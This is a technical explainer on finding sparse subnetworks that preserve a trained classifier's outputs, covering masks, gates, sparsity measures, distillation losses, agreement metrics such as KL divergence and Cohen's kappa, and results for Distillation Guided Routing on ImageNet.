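# Extracting sparse subnetworks that preserve a neural network's output, by pruning and distillation

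## What a sparse, output-preserving subnetwork is

Neural network pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, usually to leave a smaller network that does nearly the same job. The remaining parts form a subnetwork, which preserves the original's output if the two give nearly the same answers to the same inputs. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice back to the late 1980s. Most people who prune want a network that runs on cheaper hardware, while others want to know which parts of a network its answers depend on.

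### The parts of a classifier

An image classifier passes an image's pixel values through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every image. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has over 23 million parameters, nearly all of them weights (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*). The values a layer computes are called its activations, and they change from image to image. In a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs.

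Between layers, most classifiers apply a simple non-linear function. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero and leaves positive ones alone: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Without some function of this kind the whole stack would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. The last layer gives one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

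$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier for it outputs 1,000 probabilities per image.

### Masks, gates and sparsity

Removing a weight means setting it to zero. Unstructured pruning does this to individual weights anywhere in the network. The weight matrices keep their shape but contain scattered zeros, so the network runs faster only with special software or hardware, as Cheng and colleagues explain. Structured pruning removes whole channels, neurons, layers or attention heads (the units a transformer uses to combine information from different places in its input). Removing a channel also removes every weight that feeds into it and every weight in the next layer that takes it as input. The result is an ordinary network with narrower layers, which needs no special software or hardware.

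A mask is a list *m* of zeros and ones, one for each removable part, with a one for every part that stays. A gate is a non-negative number that multiplies a part's output. Zero removes the part, a value below one weakens it, and a value above one strengthens it. In *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, Wang, Su and colleagues put a gate on every channel of a trained classifier and let the gates range from 0 to 10. They ruled out negative gates because these would flip the sign of a channel's activations and drastically change what the later layers receive. They allowed values above one to compensate for the shift in activations that the gates cause. Multiplying a channel by *g* has the same effect as multiplying every weight applied to it by *g*, so a gated subnetwork has one free adjustment per surviving channel. This makes it a slightly less literal part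 of the original than a masked subnetwork, which keeps the surviving weights exactly as training left them.

One mask entry or gate can also control a whole group of weights. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) shares a single gate among all the weights of a filter, so the mathematics for individual weights also applies to structured pruning.

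Sparsity is the share of a network that has been removed, so a tenth remains at 90% sparsity. The figure depends on what is counted. A convolutional layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has 256 × 256 × 9 = 589,824 weights. Removing half the channels on each side leaves 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights, so the same subnetwork has 50% sparsity in channels and 75% sparsity in weights. Neither figure determines how much computation is saved, since, as Blalock and colleagues point out, a filter takes more arithmetic to run over a large map than over a small one. Some studies of transformers count edges, which are the connections between nodes. A node is one unit that a mask can keep or drop, such as a neuron or a channel. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts edges and notes that their number grows with the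 square of the number of nodes. A network can therefore lose 99% of its edges and still use most of its nodes.

Some papers also use "sparsity" to mean the share kept rather than the share removed. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) describe a mask that removes 75% of the weights as having a "sparsity" of 25%. Wang and colleagues likewise report the share of channels kept, 13.51%, so their sparsity in the usual sense is 86.49%.

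### The problem in one formula

Write *f*(*x*) for the full network's output on an input *x*, and *f*(*x*; *m*) for the output when only the parts with a one in the mask remain. The task is then

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x;m)\big) \,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \le k$$

where *N* is the number of removable parts, *k* the number one is willing to keep, *D* some measure of the distance between two outputs, and the expectation an average over a chosen set of inputs. Bhaskar and colleagues state their problem in essentially this form, with the limit written as a minimum sparsity. Other methods drop the hard limit and add a penalty, a constant λ times the number of parts kept, as Louizos and colleagues do when they train a network on its labels. A larger λ then buys a smaller subnetwork at the price of a worse fit.

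The formula does not use the correct label of *x*. By contrast, the loss in Cheng and colleagues' definition of unstructured pruning compares the pruned network with the labels, not with the original network's outputs. The two objectives usually agree because a good classifier is mostly right. They conflict when the original network makes a mistake, because a subnetwork that corrects it does better on the labels and worse on *D*.

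Trying every mask is infeasible, because a network with *N* parts, each kept or removed, has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible masks. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, counts 74,160 nodes in a vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images), so the number of masks has more than 22,000 digits. Fixing the subnetwork's size in advance barely helps, since the number of ways to keep exactly a tenth of those nodes still has more than 10,000 digits.

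In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) carried out the exhaustive search on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different subnetworks that computed the function perfectly. For a series of networks with up to five neurons per hidden layer, they had to restrict the search to subnetworks that leave out more than 30% of the components. Even in networks too large to search exhaustively, the formula can have many equally good solutions, and a search procedure returns one of them.

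The shortcut of ranking parts one at a time can fail because parts interact. If two channels carry the same information, removing either one leaves the output unchanged, but removing both may ruin it. Practical methods therefore approximate. Some let the mask take values between zero and one during the search, so that gradient descent can adjust it. Others score the parts and accept some error from the interactions.

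### Knowledge distillation

Training one network to match another's outputs is older than its use for finding subnetworks. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used it to compress a large model, or the averaged predictions of several models, into one small enough to deploy. They trained the small network (the student) on the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) assigns to each class. These probabilities are called soft targets, to distinguish them from labels, which are hard targets that put all the probability on one class.

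Soft targets contain more information than labels because they show which wrong classes are more likely. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier has only a small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. A label doesn't distinguish between the two errors. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) notes that high probabilities for several classes may also mean that the image is close to a decision boundary, where a small change would alter the prediction.

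The difficulty is that a confident teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes are tiny. For one handwritten 2, the teacher might give the digit 3 a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the digit 7 a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup>, and for another 2 the reverse. This says which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, yet it hardly moves the training loss. The remedy is a temperature *T* in the softmax:

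$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the logits for the BMW are 10 for car, 5 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at *T* = 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at *T* = 5. The logits and the order of the classes are unchanged, but the wrong classes now contribute noticeably to the loss. Teacher and student use the same raised temperature during training, and the student returns to *T* = 1 afterwards. The gradients from the soft targets shrink as 1/*T*², so when the soft loss is combined with an ordinary loss on the labels, multiplying the soft part by *T*² keeps the two in balance. At very high temperatures, training on the soft targets is nearly equivalent to minimising the squared difference between the two networks' logits, provided that each set of logits averages zero.

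On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained on labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match soft targets at *T* = 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network with 146 errors was trained without regularisation. In a second experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, so it could learn about 3s only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly, but only after the experimenters raised its bias towards that class by an amount chosen using the test set.

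When distillation is used to extract a subnetwork, the teacher is the full network and the student is the same network with parts missing. Wang and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy between the two networks' output probabilities, plus a penalty on the gates. This requires no labels, and the gates are trained to match the full network's output even on images it gets wrong.

### Three tasks with one notation

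Papers on pruning use similar notation for masked networks regardless of the task, so it is easy to cite a result about one task as though it held for another.

One task is selection, in which the trained network's weights stay fixed and the search is only over masks or gates. Wang and colleagues do this, and the formula above describes it.

Pruning followed by retraining is far more common. Blalock and colleagues found that nearly all the strategies in the 81 papers they surveyed derive from one loop: train the network until it stops improving, score every part, remove the parts with the lowest scores, train the remaining parts further to recover the lost accuracy, and repeat. They write the result as *f*(*x*; *M* ⊙ *W*′), where ⊙ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask *M*, and the weights *W*′ may differ from the original ones. A retrained subnetwork can closely match the original's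 outputs while computing them with weights the original never had.

Frankle and Carbin wanted to explain why pruned networks had proved hard to train from scratch, which is surprising if the removed weights were unnecessary. They trained a network from random initial weights θ<sub>0</sub>, removed the smallest trained weights, and reset the remaining ones to their values in θ<sub>0</sub>. The lottery ticket hypothesis states that a randomly initialised dense network contains a subnetwork *m* ⊙ θ<sub>0</sub>, the winning ticket, which can be trained alone to at least the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps and with far fewer weights. The starting values matter as well as the mask. On a small fully connected network for MNIST, winning tickets kept the original accuracy with up to about 97% of the weights removed, while the same masks with new random weights began to lose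 accuracy at about 79%. These experiments used small networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and they concern what a subnetwork can learn. A winning ticket is trained separately and ends with its own weights, so it is not a part of the trained network either.

Only selection yields a literal part of the trained model, but choosing a mask can itself achieve much of what training does. Cheng and colleagues describe a finding by Ramanujan and colleagues that a wide and deep enough network with random, untrained weights contains a subnetwork that matches the performance of a trained network with the same number of parameters. The full random network was not already classifying images. Likewise, a subnetwork made entirely of a trained model's original weights may produce the right outputs through a computation that the full model does not perform.

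### Compression and interpretation

People who prune for compression want to save storage, computation or energy, and they judge the pruned network mainly by its accuracy. They are free to retrain it, and it doesn't have to agree with the original on every image. Blalock and colleagues report that light pruning sometimes raises accuracy, which is a bonus for compression. But a network that is right more often than the original must disagree with it on some images, so it slightly fails to preserve the original's output.

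For interpretation, the subnetwork is used as evidence about the network it came from. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, describe using weight masks this way. A search finds which weights a classifier needs to keep its performance on a subset of the data, and researchers can then look among those weights for whatever handles that subset. Such a subnetwork has to consist of the original weights and repeat the original network's mistakes. Zhang warns that training a mask against the labels rewards it for correcting those mistakes.

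Here, unlike in compression, the unit of size matters because someone has to read the result. Zhang pruned a vision transformer to 70% and 90% weight sparsity, retrained it, and extracted class circuits, which are small sets of nodes that reproduce a model's decision about one class. The pruned models' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights as the unpruned model's, but no fewer nodes, so a reader would have at least as many nodes to interpret.

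Compression and interpretation also call for different treatment of the missing parts. Compression sets them to zero, because a part that is always zero doesn't need to be computed. In interpretation, zeros can mislead because a part may rarely output zero, in which case the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Zhang replaces each missing node's activation with its average. Bhaskar and colleagues use activations from a slightly altered input that calls for a different answer. This requires running the full model on the altered input, so their subnetworks save no computation, however sparse they are.

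## Choosing which outputs to preserve and how to measure agreement

To use the formula for extracting a subnetwork, we must choose which outputs to include in the average and which distance *D* to use. Different choices give different subnetworks of the same trained network. We must also choose how to measure agreement after extraction, and this measure can differ from the loss minimised during the search.

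### One image, one class or every output

The narrowest scope is a single image. The critical data routing paths method, for example, fits a separate set of gates to each image. A wider scope is one class against the rest, so the subnetwork only has to make a binary distinction, such as alligator or not. One can instead preserve an internal feature, such as a channel halfway through the network. Every later layer can then be removed, because it doesn't affect that channel. The widest scope is all of a classifier's outputs over a whole dataset.

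Narrower scopes permit smaller subnetworks. A mask that keeps *D* below some limit on every image in a set also does so on any subset, so the smallest mask for a subset is never larger than the smallest mask for the whole set. The same reasoning applies to outputs. A mask that exactly reproduces all 1,000 ImageNet probabilities also reproduces the network's answer about whether an image shows an alligator, but a mask that has to preserve only that answer can drop whatever the network uses only to tell a violin from a guitar.

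Subnetworks extracted for one image or one class also support narrower conclusions. A one-image subnetwork shows that certain channels are enough to produce the answer for that image, but it may fail on another photograph of the same animal. A subnetwork for the alligator class can agree with the full network that a photograph of a zebra doesn't show an alligator, but still give "lion" the highest logit.

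A search for a subnetwork that recognizes one class also needs images of other classes. If every image showed an alligator, a subnetwork that always outputs yes would agree perfectly with the full network. Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, extracted a subnetwork for each ImageNet class from the classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50. For each class, they fitted channel gates to 1,000 images of that class and 1,000 from other classes. Their loss compares the full network's yes-or-no probability with the subnetwork's and penalizes large gate values.

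A network's 1,000 logits can be turned into a yes-or-no answer about one class in more than one way. Wang, Hu and Su apply the sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), to that class's logit, and observe that the full networks already perform well as one-class classifiers. However, this method ignores the other 999 logits. If the logit for alligator is 10 and the logit for crocodile is 12, the sigmoid gives alligator a probability above 0.9999, although the classifier predicts crocodile. Zhang instead compares the class's logit with the largest of the others, so a circuit outputs yes exactly when its class has the highest logit.

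Zhang's results also give a rough idea of how much scope matters. One set of circuits had to predict the labels of all 1,000 classes, while another only had to separate one class from the rest. In the unpruned vision transformer, 11.9% of the nodes appeared in at least 90% of the all-class circuits, compared with 2.66% for the one-class circuits. A circuit that must also classify the other images has to keep the nodes that do this, so those nodes appear in nearly every circuit. The two procedures also differed in other ways, including the target, so scope may not explain the whole gap.

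### Labels, decisions, probabilities, logits or activations

The full network has probabilities *p*, logits *z* and activations *h*, and the subnetwork has probabilities *q*, logits *z*′ and activations *h*′. In a hypothetical example, the full network gives three classes the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) on some image. Subnetwork A gives (0.65, 0.25, 0.10) and subnetwork B gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). All three networks choose class 1, the correct label.

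| Target | Loss on one image | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label *y* | $-\log q_y$ | 0.431 | 0.020 |
| Full network's decision *c* | $-\log q_c$ | 0.431 | 0.020 |
| Full network's probabilities | $\sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$ | 0.007 | 0.594 |
| Full network's logits | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (z_j - z'_j)^2$ | 0.024 | 3.09 |
| Full network's activations | $\sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell - h'_\ell \rVert^2$ | depends on the layers | depends on the layers |

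The label loss prefers B, because it always falls as the subnetwork becomes more confident in the correct class, even beyond the full network's own confidence. The loss on probabilities, called the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, prefers A by a wide margin. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Most of B's divergence comes from class 2, to which the full network gives twenty times as much probability as B does. (The figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

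Using the full network's decision as the target removes the subnetwork's reward for correcting the full network's mistakes. The subnetwork can still become overconfident, because greater certainty in that decision still lowers the loss.

Zhang tested how far a mask trained on labels can depart from the model's behavior by using labels for a rule that the model doesn't follow. The mask had to make the model classify images of an unrelated class as class *c*. Masks that kept 19.0% of the unpruned model's nodes matched these labels on 92.9% of held-out images. Masks trained on random labels, which follow no rule, stayed near chance at 52.5%. Circuits trained on ordinary labels also differed from the model. In a model that Zhang had pruned to 90% weight sparsity, they separated their class from the rest with 90.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the model itself. Zhang therefore fits circuits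 to the model's own decisions.

KL divergence is closely related to the cross-entropy used in distillation:

$$-\sum_j p_j \log q_j = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) - \sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The last term, the entropy of *p*, doesn't depend on the subnetwork, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence. A perfect match gives a KL divergence of 0 but a cross-entropy equal to the entropy, which is 0.802 in the example above. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. KL(*p* ‖ *q*) weights each class by the full network's probability, and exchanging *p* and *q* changes B's divergence from 0.594 to 0.277.

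Logit matching gives all classes equal weight, however improbable they are. Suppose the full network gives "carrot" a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the subnetwork gives it 10<sup>−9</sup>, with nearly everything else unchanged. The KL divergence rises by less than 0.00001, but the carrot logit has moved by 6.9 and adds about 24 to the logit loss. With 1,000 classes, a small subnetwork can use much of its limited capacity to match differences that never affect an answer. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, suggest a moderate temperature, such as 4, for a student much smaller than its teacher, so that it concentrates on the teacher's most probable classes. Adding the same constant to all of a network's logits also increases the squared difference without changing the probabilities, so the figures in the table use logits that average zero.

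Activation matching also constrains the network's intermediate steps. If the activations entering the last layer match exactly and that layer is intact, the outputs match. An approximate match may not preserve the answer, because a deviation that has no effect on later layers can have the same squared error as one that changes the answer. Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20 teacher into a student with the same architecture on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared activations using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical activations. The score ranged from about 0.89 to 0.94 across the network's three stages, but teacher and student chose the same class on only 77% of test images. Starting the student from the teacher's initial random weights raised the similarity slightly but left the agreement unchanged.

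### Accuracy, agreement, KL divergence and kappa

Accuracy compares a subnetwork's predictions with the labels, so it measures agreement with the original network only indirectly. Two networks that each classify 80% of images correctly can agree on anywhere from 60% to 100% of the images, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Top-1 agreement directly measures the share of images on which both networks give the highest probability to the same class.

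Top-1 agreement misses changes in confidence, which can be large. Zhang finetuned the unpruned vision transformer on labels, and the result agreed with the original on 90.0% of 5,000 validation images. A copy with 70% of its weights removed, then trained to match the original's probabilities, agreed on 90.7%. However, the finetuned model's KL divergence from the original was 0.75 nats, while the pruned model's was 0.15. Most of this gap came from differences in average confidence, which was 0.78 for the original, 0.89 for the finetuned model and 0.75 for the pruned model. Dividing the finetuned model's logits by 1.62 reduced its divergence to 0.20 nats.

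High agreement may also be weak evidence that the subnetwork resembles its parent in particular. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest can agree with the strongest on at most 60% of images, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%, because both are usually right. As a control, they trained another student by the same procedure from an independent teacher and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. Such students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as its own student did. A subnetwork's agreement with its parent needs a similar comparison before it counts as evidence of anything specific to the parent.

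Rare classes cause a different problem. Suppose the full network answers "alligator" on 5 of 100 images and the subnetwork never does. They agree on 95 images, although the subnetwork has lost the class altogether. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two sets of answers would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each network gave each answer as often as it does now, but independently of the other. For the subnetwork that never answers "alligator", the expected agreement is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. If the subnetwork answered "alligator" on four of the five images and on one other image, agreement would rise only to 98%, but kappa would be (0.98 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.79.

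The choice between kappa and raw agreement can change a conclusion. When Zhang compared circuits with equal kappa, those of a distilled model pruned to 90% weight sparsity contained a share of the nodes 0.84 percentage points larger than those of the unpruned model. With equal raw agreement, the share was 0.53 points smaller, though the uncertainty was large enough to include no difference. The pruned model seldom predicted the class, so much of its circuits' raw agreement would be expected by chance.

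Kappa depends on the mix of images, so a value from a set where half the images show the class isn't comparable with one from a set where 5% do. It also doesn't replace the independent-student control. When a network chooses among 1,000 classes about equally often, chance agreement is around 0.1%, so kappa hardly differs from raw agreement, even if most of that agreement comes from both networks being right.

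### Equal accuracy with different answers

Stanton and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy and agreement in self-distillation, where it should be smallest because the student has the same architecture as the teacher and could match it perfectly by learning the same weights. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities, without labels. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 teacher classified 74.8% of test images correctly and its student 75.3%, but the two chose the same class on only 85.5% of images.

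Distillation can produce a close copy on an easy problem. When the teacher was a small network trained on only 200 images of handwritten digits, a student given enough extra images reached over 99% agreement with it. On CIFAR-100, Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images, but agreement stayed below 80%. As agreement rose, the student's accuracy fell, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher and was now copying more of the teacher's errors. In self-distillation, adding the true labels to the loss improved accuracy but not agreement.

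The choice of images is part of the problem. In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues split the CIFAR-100 training images in half and trained a group of teacher networks on one half. Students trained on the other half matched the teachers more closely than students trained on the same half, but were less accurate. Fresh images improved agreement only slightly, however, and optimisation was a larger obstacle. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

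Starting the student close to the teacher did help. Stanton and colleagues initialized the student with a mixture of the teacher's trained weights and random ones. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, training ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. This is mildly encouraging for extracting subnetworks, since a masked network starts from the teacher's own weights. But pruning also moves the network away from its teacher, and these experiments didn't include pruned students, so they don't show how much of the network one can remove before training ends in a poor solution again.

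*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between agreement and performance in distilled language models.

Compression without distillation also changes answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models before and after compression, mostly by quantization, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits. Across six quantization schemes and seven question-answering tasks, accuracy changed by 0 to 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they call flips. Flips exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, so they understate top-1 disagreement. When they removed weights with Wanda, which ranks each weight by its magnitude times the size of its input, flips increased steadily with sparsity while accuracy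 barely changed.

Compressing a model can turn nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a change to a wrong answer may only produce another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. Small disturbances mostly change answers with small margins, and wrong answers tend to have smaller margins than right ones. In their tests, quantizing Llama 2 70B to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its correct answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. The higher rate of change among wrong answers makes up for the lower chance that each change produces a right answer.

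More recent work also finds flips in image classifiers, but at a lower rate. According to *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), converting image classifiers to 8-bit arithmetic either damaged their accuracy or preserved it but changed 2.4 to 4.1% of their decisions. Conversion uses a small set of calibration images to choose the numerical ranges. Two conversions of the same network, each with its own 256 calibration images, disagreed about as often. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), a quantized ResNet-50 correctly classified 30.1% of images with low output similarity and 70.8% of the rest, which fits the idea that compression mainly disturbs answers that were already doubtful. The rates can be much higher in small language models. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared an 8-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model with a copy at about 6 bits.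 Their accuracies were 49.5% and 49.8%, but they gave different answers to 15.8% of questions.

Quantization keeps every weight but at lower precision, so these results don't measure the effect of removing parts of a network. *As easy as PIE* (2025) uses the term "pruned identified exemplars" for examples on which pruned and unpruned models disagree. It finds them by comparing the majority answers of several pruned models with those of several unpruned ones, which helps separate the effect of pruning from random variation between training runs. This method suits questions about pruning in general, but someone who has extracted a subnetwork from one particular model still has to compare the subnetwork with that model.

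When a paper reports only KL divergence, readers may want to estimate how many answers changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested such estimates on 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models, including pruned ones. For small disturbances, the gap between the top two logits shifts in proportion to the disturbance, while KL divergence grows with the square of the disturbance. The number of changed answers therefore grows roughly as the square root of the divergence, so halving the divergence removes only about 30% of the changes.

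The conversion also depends on how the divergence is spread across images. A subnetwork with a divergence of 0.01 on each of 100 images has the same average as one with a divergence of 1 on a single image and 0 on the rest, but the second can change at most one answer. Felicio found that the factor relating changed choices to the square root of KL varied fourfold between models and texts. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, was a steadier guide. The rate of changed choices was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. That ratio comes from language models and may not carry over to images, but in any classifier the top choice can change only if the total variation is at least half the margin. In the three-class example the margin is 0.50, so the total variation must reach 0.25 for the answer to change.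 Subnetwork A's total variation is only 0.05. Subnetwork B's is 0.28, which is large enough, but B moved towards class 1 and so kept the same answer.

Pruned models that agree equally well with the original can differ widely in accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. Both had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats from the original and nearly the same rate of changed choices. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while pruning with Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

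## Learning a mask while the network's weights stay fixed

Once we have chosen which outputs to preserve, the most direct way to search for the mask is to freeze the trained weights, attach one adjustable number to every removable part, and train only those numbers. The network still processes images and a loss still compares outputs, but gradient descent changes these numbers, called gates or mask entries, instead of the weights.

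### Distillation Guided Routing

Wang and colleagues did this for single images with a method they named Distillation Guided Routing, which produces their critical data routing paths. They put a non-negative gate on each channel of a trained classifier and minimised

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i(g) \; + \; \lambda \sum_c g_c \qquad \text{with } g_c \ge 0$$

where *p* stands for the full network's probabilities on the image, *q*(*g*) for the gated network's probabilities, and *g*<sub>c</sub> for the gate on channel *c*. The cross-entropy on the left rewards agreement with the full network. The penalty on the right is the L1 norm of the gates, which is just their sum because no gate is negative. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.05. For one image, the procedure runs as follows:

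1. Run the full network and record its probabilities and its top class.
2. Set every gate to 1, so that the gated network is identical to the full one.
3. Compute the loss, take one gradient step on the gates (learning rate 0.1, momentum 0.9), and clip them to the range from 0 to 10.
4. Run the gated network again. If its top class still matches the full network's and the loss is the lowest so far, save the gates.
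5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the gates have had 30 updates, all on the same image, then return the saved gates. If no update passed the check in step 4, return all gates at 1, which is the whole network.

The critical nodes are the channels whose gates end above zero.

The penalty has a gradient of 0.05 on every positive gate, so a gate falls unless lowering it would raise the cross-entropy by more than 0.05 nats per unit of gate. Only the penalty moves the gate of a channel that has no effect on the output. With momentum in its usual form, such a gate takes 29 of the 30 steps to fall from 1 to 0, and is still at 0.61 after 15 steps. The number of steps and the learning rate therefore affect the sparsity as much as λ does. By the same calculation, a gate ends slightly above zero if the cross-entropy offsets as little as 7% of the penalty at every step, so the critical nodes can include channels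 that hardly matter.

### Results on ImageNet

Wang and colleagues ran the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers and 4,224 convolutional channels. On average it kept 13.51% of the channels, about 570 per image. They compared it with two greedy procedures, one based on the size of a channel's weights and the other on the size of its activations. Each procedure repeatedly ranks the remaining channels and removes the lowest 2% until the top class changes. Both stopped with about 89% of the channels left. The paper's *Supplementary Material* adds results for AlexNet and ResNet-50. The table gives sparsity as the share of gated channels removed.

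| Network | Method | Channel sparsity | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Full network | 0% | 89.99% |
| | Greedy, by weight size | 10.77% | 85.42% |
| | Greedy, by activation size | 11.23% | 84.85% |
| | Distillation Guided Routing | 86.49% | 88.54% |
| AlexNet | Full network | 0% | 78.65% |
| | Greedy, by weight size | 6.80% | 73.68% |
| | Greedy, by activation size | 11.87% | 71.71% |
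| | Distillation Guided Routing | 77.57% | 77.21% |
| ResNet-50 | Full network | 0% | 92.58% |
| | Greedy, by activation size | 27.68% | 87.32% |
| | Distillation Guided Routing | 87.98% | 89.14% |

The table omits top-1 accuracy because it must be the same for every method. Each procedure returns only gates that leave the top class unchanged, so every VGG-16 subnetwork predicts the same class as the full network, and all the methods score 70.79%. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five most probable, can change, and it fell by 1.45 percentage points on VGG-16 and 3.44 on ResNet-50.

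The gap in sparsity between 86% and 11% is large, but the comparison favours the learned gates in several ways. The greedy procedures rank channels without measuring their effect on the output, and they can't rescale the channels they keep. They also stop at the first change of top class, whereas Distillation Guided Routing can continue after a wrong answer and correct it at a later step. The experiment shows that fitting gates to the output works far better than ranking channels by size, but not how much of the advantage comes from better selection and how much from rescaling.

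The 86.49% is also an average over 50,000 subnetworks, each fitted to one photograph. A single subnetwork for all the images would have to be much larger. The figure covers only convolutional channels. About 89% of VGG-16's weights are in its three fully connected layers, which have no gates, although switching off a channel in the last convolutional layer also disables the weights that take it as input. In ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues gated only the outputs of the network's 16 blocks, not the channels inside them.

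Wang and colleagues also tested whether the full network depends on the channels with the largest gates. For each image, they switched off only the top 1% of its critical nodes in the full VGG-16, which is about six of the 4,224 channels, or 0.13%. Top-1 accuracy fell by 33.84 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by 26.92. With all the critical nodes off, accuracy fell nearly to zero. They report no run with random channels or with the most active ones. Six random channels would be unlikely to do so much damage, but we don't know how much better the gates are than a simple ranking by activation for finding important channels.

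### Selection and rescaling

Because gates can take any value from 0 to 10, Distillation Guided Routing rescales channels as well as selecting them. The gates of successive layers multiply, so small changes compound. If every gate in 13 layers fell to 0.9, the signal at the end would shrink to about a quarter of its size (ignoring biases), and raising a few gates could restore it. The L1 penalty encourages such shrinkage because it is proportional to each gate's value. A penalty on the number of channels kept would be the same for a gate of 0.1 as for a gate of 1.

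Whether a subnetwork preserves the full network's prediction can depend on whether the channels it keeps are rescaled. Suppose channels A, B and C add 2, 1 and 1 to the logit for "cat", and the runner-up's logit stays at 2.5. The full network predicts "cat" because its logit is 4. A mask that keeps A unchanged and drops B and C lowers that logit to 2, so the prediction changes. If A instead has a gate of 1.5, with B and C still at 0, the logit is 3 and the network still predicts "cat".

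Wang and colleagues mention that thresholding the gates yields a binary mask. However, their procedure checks the top class using the unthresholded gates, so the network may predict a different class with the binary mask. They preferred to keep the gate values and used them to compare images and detect adversarial ones (images altered to fool the classifier). Selecting channels also needs care, because removing early channels changes what later ones receive, and a fitted mask can include neurons that were silent in the full network.

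### One set of gates for a class

Wang, Hu and Su used the same kind of gates but fitted one set to each class instead of each image. With a yes-or-no answer, minimising the KL divergence amounts to minimising the binary cross-entropy, so their loss is

$$-a\log b-(1-a)\log(1-b) \; + \; \lambda \sum_c g_c$$

where *a* is the full network's probability that the image belongs to the class, *b* is the subnetwork's, and λ is again 0.05.

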